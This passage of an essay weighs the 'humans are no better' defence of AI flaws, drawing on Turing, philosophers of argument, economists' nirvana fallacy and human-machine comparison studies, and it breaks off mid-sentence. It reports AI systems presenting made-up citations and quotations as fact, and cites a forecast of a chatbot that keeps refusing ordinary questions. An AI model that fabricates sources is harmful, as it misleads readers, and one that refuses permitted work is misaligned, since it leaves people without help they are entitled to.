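# "But humans are no better": what comparisons with people can and cannot settle in arguments about AI's flaws

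## What is the "humans are no better" reply, and where does it come from?

The humans-too reply is a common answer to criticism of artificial intelligence. A critic points out a flaw in an AI system, such as a false statement, an inconsistent answer, a biased decision or a large electricity bill, and a defender answers that people have the same flaw. The mathematician Alan Turing used a version of this reply in 1947, before anyone had finished building the computer he was talking about.

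False references often prompt this reply. Early in 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received a notice that a dentistry paper had cited him, but he did not recognise the cited work. Its title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online before any journal publication) he had released in 2021, but the reference listed it as published in the journal *Nature*, where it had never appeared. Cabanac likened a paper with such references to a plane flying with bolts that do not exist. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that one of the dentistry paper's authors traced the citation to an AI system's suggestion.

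When critics complain that AI invents facts, its defenders often reply that human memory does too. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the methods behind today's systems, said in a talk in Toronto that these errors "are exactly what people do, we do it all the time". The psychologist Gary Marcus transcribed the passage in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. Hinton had used Marcus's statements about how neural networks work as his example of a person making things up.

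Scholars got references wrong before chatbots existed. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Naddaf and Quill that citations already contained "so many inaccuracies", typically a misspelt name or a wrong year. But he called fabricated citations "a whole different problem". So someone can accept everything the defender says about people and still think the complaint is valid.

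### Language models, hallucinations and human baselines

Most of the systems in these disputes are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes some text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers, called weights, by running it on an enormous body of writing and adjusting them to improve its predictions. They then train it further to make its answers more useful. Shimeng Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes such models as "built to predict probable words, not verify facts".

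A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. References are easy to hallucinate because they follow such regular patterns. Naddaf and Quill examine one AI-generated citation of a nonexistent article on brief mental-health treatments. The listed first author is a real person who has published on that subject, the co-authors have worked with the first author, the volume number fits the year, and the identifier begins like others from the same journal. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that general-purpose chatbots asked for references "synthesise plausible-looking ones" from patterns they learned in training and never consult a catalogue.

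Some writers dislike the word "hallucination". Benning (2023), in *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors*, objects that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a basis in reality, and prefers "confabulation", which psychologists use to mean filling a gap in memory with something false and believing it. "Confabulation" is arguably a more accurate description of the output, but it also implies a comparison with people, and Hinton used it in his talk.

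Developers have reduced the problem, partly by having the system fetch relevant documents and base its answer on them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that these efforts have made AI more accurate, though not 100 percent accurate. It also mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job that year for publishing quotations that an AI system had made up.

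A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can give different AI systems the same test. A benchmark score alone doesn't show how well people would have done. For that, researchers need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Anyone who replies that humans are no better is making a claim about what a human baseline would show, whether or not anybody has measured one.

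### Turing's plea for fair play

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an electronic computer planned for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *Alan Turing*, the University of Auckland's timeline of his life, describes the lecture as the first public one to mention computer intelligence. Most of the lecture is about engineering, such as adding circuits, punched cards, and "instruction tables", what we now call programs. Near the end he discussed an argument from mathematical logic that seemed to show no machine could be intelligent.

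The argument rests on results from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Alonzo Church and Turing then proved that no mechanical procedure can always correctly sort the provable formulas of such a system from the unprovable ones. The reason is easiest to see with a machine that answers questions about machines. Suppose machine M answers any question of the form "Will this machine ever answer Yes?" A second machine, D, asks M this question about D itself. If M answers Yes, D answers No and stops, and if M answers No, D answers Yes, so M is wrong either way. M can avoid the error only by never answering. D then waits forever, and an onlooker who understands the arrangement can see that the right answer was No. The objector infers that the onlooker has a power M lacks, and that someone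 could construct a question of this kind for any machine.

In the version of the argument Turing discussed in 1947, a machine has to decide whether formulas are provable, and it cannot give an answer for some of them. A mathematician with the same job would look for new methods of proof and, according to the argument, should eventually settle any formula.

Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". The theorem rules out a machine that always answers and never errs, but a machine could be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. A mathematician trying out new methods would also blunder, and people would overlook his blunders and give him another chance, while the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". In a much-quoted sentence, Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

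Turing was rebutting a supposed proof that machines cannot be intelligent. The theorems, he went on, "say nothing about how much intelligence may be displayed" by a machine that does not claim to be infallible. Out of context, his earlier sentence can look like a general excuse for machine error. But he did not argue that making errors shows a machine is intelligent, or that its errors do no harm, and he did not say how many errors a user should tolerate.

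Turing asked for mercy when people judged a machine's intelligence, but earlier in the same lecture he was rather strict about errors in its calculations. A person calculating by hand can use common sense to judge how accurate the result is. The ACE would remove that safeguard, so Turing wanted mathematicians to prove limits on the size of the error. He also wanted programmers to build in frequent checks, so that the machine would stop when a check failed and show which one.

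In the second part of his plea, Turing compared the long training of human mathematicians to putting instruction tables into a machine. An examiner should therefore not expect the machine to write its own instructions without help. "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge", Turing remarked, and he saw no reason to ask a machine for more.

### The 1950 paper

Three years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to replace the question whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when two people played. The passing mark is thus a human baseline, set by how well a man does at deceiving. (His famous forecast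 used a different yardstick: in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.)

Turing (1950) returns to the logical argument as "the mathematical objection" and gives several replies. His short answer is that particular machines have proven limits, but people have only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. He does not want to dismiss the objection so lightly, however. When a machine answers the critical question wrongly, the onlooker feels superior. Turing accepts that this feeling is genuine but gives it little weight, because we "too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to be entitled to much pleasure in the machine's failure. The onlooker has also beaten only one machine, and another may well be able to answer the same question.

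The remark about human error is nearly the modern form of the humans-too reply, but it is weaker than Turing's short answer. A believer in the objection can admit that people give wrong answers because they are tired, careless or ignorant, and still hold that a mathematician with enough time and care has no limit of the kind that binds M. The short answer is harder for such a person to meet, because they would have to prove exactly that claim. Turing concluded only that the objection fails to establish a disability that machines have and people lack. He did not claim to have shown that human minds are subject to the same theorem, or that any computer of his day could think.

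Elsewhere in the paper, he answered a complaint that now sounds odd, that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought it confused two kinds of error. An "error of functioning" occurs when a fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An "error of conclusion" occurs when the machine works as designed but prints something false. He expected a machine that drew general conclusions from experience to draw wrong ones occasionally. The false citation of Cabanac's work fits the description of an error of conclusion well, because a language model can produce such a citation without malfunctioning.

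### The reply today

In August 2025 the writer Daniel Miessler revived the demand for fair play, this time for language models, in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*. He compares calling AI stupid because it cannot count the b's in "blueberry" to calling Einstein stupid because he could barely dress himself. One standard complaint is that models give different answers to the same question. Miessler replies that a hundred security experts would assess a system in a hundred ways, and that one expert assessing the same target ten times would give varying results. Another complaint is that models make things up as they go along. He replies that people in mid-sentence rarely know how the sentence will end, and that a list of favourite restaurants made from memory on Monday may differ from Wednesday's. He answers "Fair enough" to the complaint that AI output is trash, but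 asks whether the critic has dealt with telephone customer service lately.

Miessler appeals to everyday experience and gives no measurements. Someone could measure the security experts' consistency by having the same people repeat an assessment and comparing the variation in their answers with the variation in a model's. The restaurant list is a weaker case because hardly anyone relies on it.

A month later Per Axbom, who writes on digital ethics, called the argument that AI may err because people err "bizarre". He wrote that he uses a calculator when he wants the right answer "ALL THE TIME", and has no use for one that is sometimes wildly wrong and gives no sign of how confident it is. He conceded that calculators do not write poems in the style of the Mad Hatter, but thought he could perhaps do without such poems. The analogy is persuasive for arithmetic, where a cheap device can carry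 out an exact method. It is less persuasive for summarising a contract or drafting a letter, since no calculator does those jobs.

Axbom added that AI does not really make mistakes, because it only follows its programming, which people wrote. Turing's distinction is an answer to the claim about mistakes, because a program can run exactly as designed and still print a falsehood. The point that people wrote the programming is harder to dismiss. In an earlier post, from January 2024, Axbom had complained that the humans-too reply treats the machine as separate from the people who build, deploy and use it, so that they "become invisible".

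People use the reply to answer more than complaints about wrong answers. On 20 February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took questions in New Delhi at an event that the *Indian Express* held alongside the India AI Impact Summit (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, 2026). Asked about the electricity that AI consumes, he answered, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He said this takes twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time, and before that the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. Gizmodo described an icy reception online.

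Altman's full answer was more careful than the widely quoted line. According to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he called the concern about energy "fair" and wanted a quick move to nuclear, wind and solar power. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and that AI has "probably" caught up already on that measure. In June 2025 he had estimated that a ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. A human brain, at roughly 20 watts, uses that much in about a minute, so his claim is plausible for questions that take a person longer than that. But the comparison does little to address concerns about total energy use, because people eat whether or not a data centre is running, and the data centre's electricity is additional.

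The same premise can also support a much more cautious conclusion. The Content Wrangler's *When Humans Hallucinate*, an article for technical writers, starts from a billboard that asked why anyone should trust AI when nobody would hire an employee who was wrong 10 percent of the time. The designer Christopher Noessel had responded with examples of people's false beliefs and memories. The article accepts his examples and concludes that neither people nor AI systems deserve automatic trust, so somebody has to check the work of both.

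That is quite different from Miessler's aim, which was to get critics to stop applying an unfair standard, and even more different from Hinton's, which was to answer the charge that neural networks understand nothing. "People do it too" may be true in all three cases but support only one of the conclusions, so we need to know what the speaker is trying to prove before we can judge the reply.

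## Is the reply a fallacy?

Robin K. Hill, in *Observation of Bias*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, discusses AI systems that make life-changing decisions, for example about loan applications. She kept meeting versions of one argument in their defence, which she cut down to three lines:

1. AI systems show bias.
2. People show bias.
3. Therefore we should use AI systems.

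Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, grants both premises and points out that the conclusion doesn't follow. She thinks people should keep making these decisions, but when she tried to write down the argument for that, she got the same two premises, followed by "Therefore we should use people." She concluded that this argument has the same structure and the same flaw.

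Swapping "AI systems" and "people" leaves the two premises unchanged but reverses the conclusion, so the premises can't favour either side. The word "show" also doesn't specify the amounts. A bank shows bias whether its staff wrongly refuse one applicant in a thousand or its software wrongly refuses one in five.

Each side therefore needs a further premise. Hill thinks the defenders of AI assume either that AI systems draw fewer biased conclusions than people do or that developers can free them of bias with some more work. She writes that either may be true but considers neither well substantiated. Her own side relies on the premises that people sometimes recognise their own bias and that AI systems don't. By "people" she means clerks reviewing paperwork, institutions investigating their own practices, and society as a whole. Society in the United States, for example, paid full attention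 to one kind of unfairness only after a long struggle for civil rights. She admits that people notice such things slowly and painfully.

Even with these additions, the case for people is incomplete. People can notice bias both in machines and in themselves, as Hill's post illustrates, and a bank that uses software to make loan decisions still has auditors, customers and critics. Hill would also need to show that these observers catch and correct bias in human decisions sooner than bias in software, and that the difference is big enough to matter. That may be true, but finding out would require studying institutions.

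### Four arguments in the same words

Hill's three lines are about which option to use. Suppose instead that a critic complains, "This system invents citations," and a defender answers that people do too. The defender could have any of four arguments in mind.

On the excuse reading, the defender wants the critic to put up with the flaw:

1. This system invents citations.
2. People invent citations too.
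3. Therefore it is acceptable for this system to invent citations.

To make this argument valid, the defender has to add that whatever people do is acceptable, which hardly anyone believes. A university that caught a professor inventing references would not drop the matter because other professors had done it. The defender could instead add that we tolerate this flaw in people for a reason that also applies to the system. That works for a misspelt name or a wrong year, which an editor can forgive whoever made the mistake, because readers can usually still find the work. But readers can't find an article that doesn't exist, so that reason doesn't cover invented references. Hosseini's remark about older citations also weakens the second premise, since the typical human error he described was a wrong detail in a reference to a real work, a smaller fault than the one the critic complained about.

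The counterexample reading is an answer to a critic who treats invented citations as proof that the system understands nothing:

1. According to the critic, anything that invents citations does not understand its subject.
2. Some people who understand their subject invent citations, for instance when they quote from memory.
3. Therefore the critic's rule is false, and inventing citations does not prove a lack of understanding.

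This argument is valid, because one exception is enough to refute a universal claim. Hinton argued along these lines when he said that people make things up all the time. The argument is sound only if the critic did make a universal claim and the person's mistake is of the same kind as the system's. A critic who says only that invented citations are evidence of poor understanding can admit a few exceptions and keep the point. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

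On the choice reading, somebody has a job to give out:

1. Someone needs a list of references, and the real options are this system and a research assistant.
2. The assistant's list would be at least as faulty, counting the trouble of finding and fixing the errors.
3. Therefore the invented citations are no reason to prefer the assistant.

Both premises are factual claims, and the second is a version of the first assumption that Hill attributed to AI's defenders. The conclusion is narrower than hers, because the assistant might still be the better choice for reasons of privacy or cost.

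*Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* (2026) gives a careful argument of this kind. Kumar, Themelis and their coauthors are faculty and students at Boston University's Mind and Morality Lab who disagree with one another about AI. They grant that language models hallucinate, and add that "humans make mistakes too". They think what matters is whether you would make more errors or grasp fewer truths without the model, given that you probably can't call the world's leading expert. They largely accept the complaint about citations, and don't recommend language models for finding particular papers or legal cases. They think the models are useful for getting at well-established knowledge, and they advise readers to ask for sources and consult them when the stakes are high.

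On the double-standard reading, the defender is talking about the critic:

1. The critic condemns this system for inventing citations.
2. The critic does not condemn people who invent citations in similar circumstances.
3. No difference between the two cases justifies treating them differently.
4. Therefore the critic is applying a double standard.

The second premise is about what this particular critic says and does. It would be false of Hosseini, who treats fabricated citations as much worse than careless ones. It might be true of a critic who laughs at a chatbot for getting a year wrong but ignores the same mistake from a colleague. Experiments are needed to tell whether people in general are harsher on machines. Many such charges fail on the third premise. Miessler's comparison with lists made from memory fails there because nobody is going to cite the list.

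Even a critic who is guilty of a double standard can correct it in either direction. Someone who has been strict with chatbots and lenient with colleagues could become more lenient with the chatbots or start checking the colleagues' references.

### Does "tu quoque" fit?

Answering a charge by pointing at the accuser is called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. The philosopher Scott Aikin (2008) describes the textbook form in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*. Someone recommends a plan and gives a reason for it but doesn't follow it, and the listener concludes that the reason is false or that the plan isn't worth following. In one of Aikin's examples, a father tells his son not to smoke because it is unhealthy and addictive. The son replies that the father smokes too, but the father's smoking doesn't make cigarettes any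 safer.

Aikin still thinks the son may have a point. When a speaker asks us to take something on their authority, it matters whether they sincerely believe it, and what people do is some evidence of what they believe. For the inconsistency to count, he adds, the speaker must break the rule regularly, at around the time of recommending it, and in similar circumstances. A vegetarian who once gave in to a plate of ribs is weak-willed but can still be sincere. A child who complains that her father goes to bed later than she does hasn't caught him in a double standard, because adults need less sleep.

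Suppose a professor warns students against chatbots while filling his own bibliographies with works he has never opened. His students have some reason to doubt his sincerity. They have no reason to doubt that the chatbot's citations are false, because they can look them up. Aikin makes a similar point about arguments in general: if the hypocrite has given a good argument, the listener still has to answer it. (He does allow that hypocrisy can be a reason to suspect the argument of leaving something out.)

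Defenders of AI seldom accuse the critic of anything so specific. Hinton's "we do it all the time" was about everyone. Cabanac, who found his name on an article that *Nature* never published, had invented nothing, so a defender who told him "you too" would have been wrong. Aikin also covers attacks on third parties, such as dismissing a case for climate action because Al Gore travels by plane. But in that example, the person arguing for climate action has relied on Gore as an authority. A complaint about a nonexistent article doesn't rely on people's good character, so *tu quoque* is usually the wrong name for the humans-too reply.

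Another use of hypocrisy that Aikin defends is closer to this reply. When people regularly break a rule that they have the means and motive to follow, that is some evidence that the rule is impracticable, and nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A defender of AI could similarly argue that careful scholars with access to a library and a reputation to protect still publish faulty references, so it is unreasonable to demand faultless ones.

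That is a decent argument for leniency towards scholars. To extend it to a machine, the defender has to add that the machine cannot do better than they do, which is plainly false for some tasks, as Axbom pointed out with his calculator example. For references, whether it is true depends on what we demand. Developers could come close to ensuring that the system cites only works that exist, because a program can look up every reference in a catalogue and remove those it doesn't find. It is much harder to guarantee that each work supports the sentence it is attached to, and there the scholars' failures are better evidence of what we can reasonably expect.

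Aikin also describes a way to turn the charge around, which he calls "tu quoque judo". The father who cannot give up smoking is himself evidence that smoking is addictive, so his son's retort strengthens his case. A critic of AI can use the same move by arguing that human carelessness is one reason invented citations do harm. If people are careless with references, they will probably also be careless about checking the ones a chatbot gives them, as happened with the dentistry paper.

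### When two wrongs can make a right

A better label for the excuse reading is two-wrongs reasoning, in which someone defends a wrong act by pointing to other wrong acts. Textbooks call the version that appeals to what everybody does "common practice". Groarke's *When Two Wrongs Make A Right* discusses an example of two-wrongs reasoning from 1971, when Canadian members of parliament asked the visiting Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about his country's problems with Jews and Ukrainians. He answered that such problems existed around the world, and mentioned black people in the United States and the Irish in the United Kingdom. Like Kosygin, who wasn't accusing only the Canadians who had asked, a defender of AI usually isn't accusing only the critic.

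Groarke, a philosopher, agrees that Kosygin's answer failed, but he rejects the textbook view that such reasoning always fails. Injuring someone and lying are normally wrong, but a person may injure someone to stop an attack, and Socrates would have us lie to a would-be murderer who asks where his victim is. Groarke thinks that when such reasoning succeeds, the act responds to the other wrong and tries to prevent or relieve its unjust consequences, and no morally preferable response would serve as well. Kosygin's answer lacked the first of these features, since discrimination in the Soviet Union did nothing for black Americans or the Irish.

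A chatbot's invented citations fail for the same reason. They don't repair the damage from scholars' wrong citations, and they give the next reader more false references to deal with. The bank in Hill's example could be in a better position. Suppose its loan officers have been turning down too many applicants from one part of town, and it brings in software that also treats some applicants unfairly, though far fewer. The bank is responding to a wrong and reducing it. If it has no better remedy, such as a second officer who reviews each refusal, it meets both of Groarke's conditions. But its defence is then the choice reading, a numerical comparison between real options, and it is sound only because the bank has added facts that the original excuse lacked.

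The example also shows that the bank has to justify the unfair refusals, because it chose to use the software and could have chosen not to.

### What about people?

Another label is whataboutism, the habit of answering a criticism with "What about…?" and some other case. In *Whataboutisms*, Bowell (2023) begins her analysis with Billy, whose father asks him to tidy his room before football practice. Billy refuses, protesting that his brother Bobby's room is just as bad and Bobby was allowed to go out. Bowell notes that this is not strictly a *tu quoque*, since Billy isn't accusing his father of having an untidy room. Billy may even be right that his father is unfair, but his room is still a mess, and he is wrong to assume that if the situation is unfair to one person, nobody should have to act.

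Bowell compares this with a case at work. A manager asks Taylor to give up a weekend for an urgent project, but doesn't ask Rowan, who has a hockey final. Taylor asks, "What about Rowan?" Bowell thinks the unfairness does seem to count against this request, unless something justifies it, such as Rowan having given up a match to work an earlier weekend. The cases seem to differ because Taylor is disputing who should have to work the weekend, whereas Billy's room needs tidying whatever happens to Bobby's.

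Most complaints about AI errors are like the one about Billy's room, because a false citation misleads a reader no matter how many false citations people have written. But some disputes are about who should bear a burden. If a regulator required AI companies to publish their error rates and required nothing of human-run services that do the same work, the companies could fairly ask Taylor's question.

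Bowell also discusses the fallacy of relative privation, or "not as bad as", which is dismissing a problem because a more serious one exists. Kumar and colleagues expect this objection when they defend AI's use of electricity and water. They compare the environmental impact of one query with that of driving a car four feet, and insist that "This isn't whataboutism", because they are showing that the worry is out of proportion. The comparison gives a useful sense of scale to someone deciding whether to give up chatbots to help the climate. They also say that cement, steel and mining are far worse than AI data centres. This is weaker support for their view that the AI industry's impact is modest, because an industry can do less damage than cement and still do a great deal.

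The question can also be a good one. In 2020 the journalist Owen Jones asked why governments didn't treat the climate crisis with the urgency they were showing over the coronavirus. Bowell approves, because Jones was asking for more action on the climate, not less on the virus. The article for technical writers that recommended checking both human and AI work used the comparison with people in the same way, to raise the standard for both.

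Casey and Aikin's account in *What About Whataboutism?* (2024) fits the humans-too reply best. They think that someone who asks "What about…?" is making a claim about whether the other side has weighed all the relevant considerations. In the second-personal form, the speaker accuses the other person of inconsistency, much as in a *tu quoque*. In the third-personal form, the speaker accuses no one in the conversation and brings up something the discussion has left out.

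Their explanation starts from the idea that a reason for doing something is always a reason for doing it *rather than* something else. They borrow an example in which you run into a burning building and carry out a child, Tiny Tim. That sounds admirable until someone mentions that Tiny Tom was right next to him and you could just as easily have carried both. "What about Tiny Tom?" is a good question because it changes our judgement by adding an option we hadn't considered.

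This suggests testing the humans-too reply by asking what the critic wants done instead. A critic who says "This system invents citations, so don't use it" is recommending some other way of getting references. If that way is to ask a person, then "What about people?" is the right question. But a critic who says "This system invents citations, so the developer should fix it" is comparing the current system with a repaired version. People are not one of the options, so the same reply changes the subject.

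Casey and Aikin add two warnings that apply here. The first is that enough questions can make a proposal look bad by their number alone, even if each one is reasonable. In their example, Tamir suggests buying a dishwasher, and Ronda asks about the cost, the noise, the water, the residue on the glasses, the evenings when they won't be drying dishes together, and more. A defender who meets every complaint about AI with another human failing can wear a critic down in the same way. The second warning is that moral judgement isn't always about ranking bad things, and you have to look at each one separately before you can rank them. Somebody who counts a system's invented citations, for example, is producing one of the figures that a comparison with people would need.

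### The nirvana approach

Critics can make the opposite mistake by judging a real arrangement only against an ideal. In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) called this the nirvana approach. He thought many economists presented public policy as a choice "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". When they found differences between the two, they concluded that the real arrangement was inefficient. Demsetz preferred to compare real arrangements with one another, which he called the comparative institution approach. Later economists usually call the mistake the "nirvana fallacy".

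Demsetz's main example was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies would invest too little in invention, and that the government or some other non-profit body should therefore finance it. Demsetz objected that nobody can tell whether the government would do better "solely by examining the free enterprise solution". The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this to a figure-skating judge who watches only the first of two skaters and then gives the prize to the second.

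In the passage that the Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes, Demsetz allows people to use an ideal as a standard, provided that they measure every practical alternative against it and choose the one likely to fall least short. A critic of AI may therefore judge it against perfect accuracy, but it is a mistake to assume that the alternative would meet that standard.

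Jiawei Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, accuses AI policymakers of three errors that Demsetz listed. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to find fault with one option and assume that another is better. Zhang sees it in commentators who list the weaknesses of machines and call for human oversight without asking whether humans would improve the result. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore a remedy's drawbacks. Zhang's example is an article in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which he reads as demanding zero risk. He expects it to lead to a chatbot that keeps apologising and refusing to answer. The "people could be different" fallacy is to compare the real world with one in which people behave perfectly. Zhang sees it in proposals to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth. He thinks these proposals presuppose a world without careless talk.

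The complaint about human oversight is Zhang's best point, since adding a person to a process takes resources and may not help. The complaint about truth-telling is less convincing. Governments ban false advertising because sellers make false claims, and people can support such laws without imagining a world of honest sellers. In places, Zhang also seems to forget his own advice and idealize the alternative to government regulation. After listing the government's weaknesses as a regulator, he predicts that AI companies under enough market pressure will reduce the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously".

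AI in Society's *Stop Comparing AI to Humans Who Do Not Exist, or Nirvana Fallacy* (2026) applies the charge to everyday uses of AI. Its author complains that critics compare chatbots with an imaginary person who is clear, fair, self-aware and open to correction. The author would rather ask whether a student without a tutor learns more with a chatbot than with no chatbot, and whether its comments on an essay are more useful than "the silence many students receive". In both examples the realistic alternative to the machine is no help at all, which shows that the alternative isn't always a person. But a college that has just dismissed its tutors can't take their absence as given. Keeping them was a practical alternative, which Demsetz's method requires us to consider.

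Demsetz was criticising people who infer from a flaw that something better is available. A critic who only reports that a system invents citations, or who wants the developer to fix it, has not made that inference, although the second critic should consider what the fix would require. But a critic who concludes that nobody should use the system must say what people should do instead. This is easy for references, because people can search a library catalogue, which lists works that librarians have recorded. Axbom's calculator is also a real alternative, at least for arithmetic. Someone who objects to a rough overnight summary of three hundred documents may find it harder to name a better option. If the only alternative is that nobody reads the documents, pointing out mistakes in the summary isn't enough to show that nobody should use it.

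Demsetz's argument applies equally to AI's defenders. A defender who describes how people misremember, cheat and contradict themselves, and concludes that we should use the machine, has also examined only one of the two options.

The humans-too reply is a fallacy, then, when the speaker offers it only as an excuse. More evidence of human error won't help, because the speaker still hasn't given a reason to tolerate the error in anyone. The other three arguments can all be sound, but each needs more than the fact that people do it too. The first depends on whether capable people make the same mistake, the second on how the available options perform on the job, and the third on how this critic treats people in similar cases.

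## If people fail the same test, does a machine's failure still show that it cannot reason?

The counterexample reading answers a critic who argues from a failed test to a missing ability. When the ability is reasoning, the critic's argument is this:

1. Anything that can reason would pass this test.
2. This machine fails the test.
3. Therefore this machine cannot reason.

If some people who can reason also fail the test, the first premise is false and the proof collapses.

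The machine's failure can still be evidence that it cannot reason, but that evidence is weaker the more often people who can reason also fail. Suppose nine in ten people who can reason pass a test, and one in ten systems that cannot reason would pass it by luck. Failure is then nine times as likely from a system that cannot reason as from a person who can (90 percent against 10). If only half of those people pass, failure is less than twice as likely from the system (90 percent against 50).

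### A five-year-old and GPT-3

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued with Marcus about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. Marcus had asked GPT models questions about everyday situations and received some ridiculous answers, which he attributed to "a lack of cognitive models of the world". Alexander put the same questions to "the local five-year-old". She got 73 percent right, and GPT-3 got 63 percent. He asked whether this child had a model of the world.

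A five-year-old who answers Marcus's questions wrongly almost certainly has a model of the world, since she can find her way around a house and knows what happens to a dropped cup. If Marcus thought that anything with such a model would answer correctly, her wrong answers are strong evidence that he was mistaken.

One child's score can't show much else. Another five-year-old might have scored 50 or 90 percent, so we can't tell how GPT-3 compared with five-year-olds in general, let alone with adults. We also can't tell from the two percentages whether the child and GPT-3 missed the same questions, or missed them for similar reasons. She may not have known a word, or may have got bored. Marcus could fairly reply that neither would explain the mistakes of a system trained on an enormous body of writing.

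Alexander's larger theory was that human logic grows out of pattern-matching and works only when people are old enough, awake enough and paying attention. (He was "close to 50-50" on whether larger networks would develop the same ability without a new design.) His evidence included interviews that the Soviet psychologist Luria conducted with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

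Alexander took such answers as a sign that people learn abstract logic from their culture. But the man may have seen what followed and been unwilling to assert it on a stranger's word. He added, sensibly, that he could believe someone of 60 or 80 who had seen a white bear there. People too can fail a test of reasoning for reasons other than lacking the ability it is meant to test.

### Competence and performance

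Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone shows of that ability on a given occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) credits the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge.

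Firestone thinks researchers should take the same care with machines. One of his examples is image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers had produced patterns that look meaningless to people but that classifiers confidently label as, say, a crossword puzzle. This seemed to show that machine vision was nothing like ours. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "grey and white bars on a swirly background". Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction by showing them each pattern with the classifier's label and one or more random labels, such as "bagel" or "starfish", and asking which fitted best. People picked the classifier's label more often than chance. So at least some of the strange answers came partly from the fixed list, although the result falls far short of showing that classifiers see as people do.

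The method can also strengthen the case against a machine. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone gives a comparable case for machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine scored at or near chance. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and the pictures were very plain, so Firestone could find no superficial obstacle that would explain the failure. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. A defender of the networks cannot reply that people fail too, because people find the task trivial.

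In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) uses "anthropofabulation" for the bias of defining a mental ability by the way humans exercise it and exaggerating how well they do so. He thinks this flattering picture comes from introspection and tradition, and that it leads us to overlook how much help people have had. In some studies that compared apes with children, for instance, the children sat in a caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas.

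Critics had called image networks frauds because a change too small for people to notice could make a network label a panda a "gibbon". Buckner replies, in an earlier draft of *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, with an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues. They passed every image through a simulated human retina, then looked for changes that would fool several networks at once. Like the networks, people often called one altered photograph of a cat a dog when they saw it briefly. Human vision is evidently less immune to such tricks than the critics had assumed. But some difference remains, since ordinary networks are still fooled by changes that people cannot see.

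Millière and Rathkopf, also philosophers, apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024). They describe two mistakes. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is denying that a machine has an ability because it gets right answers by a different method from ours.

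Their best example of the first mistake is about grammar. Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models could match a verb to a distant subject, as in "The dogs that the man who owns the shop feeds are barking". People did better than the models on the hardest sentences, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced.

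A defender could abuse this idea by blaming every failure on some obstacle. Lampinen avoided that by naming an obstacle, removing it and measuring the improvement. When removing the obstacle doesn't help, as with Nim, the critic's case is stronger. Human failures can suggest which obstacles to test. For example, if people lose track of a long sentence because their memory is limited, a researcher can check whether length also causes the machine to fail.

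### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent argument from failure came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks, because a model may have seen the problems in training. They chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

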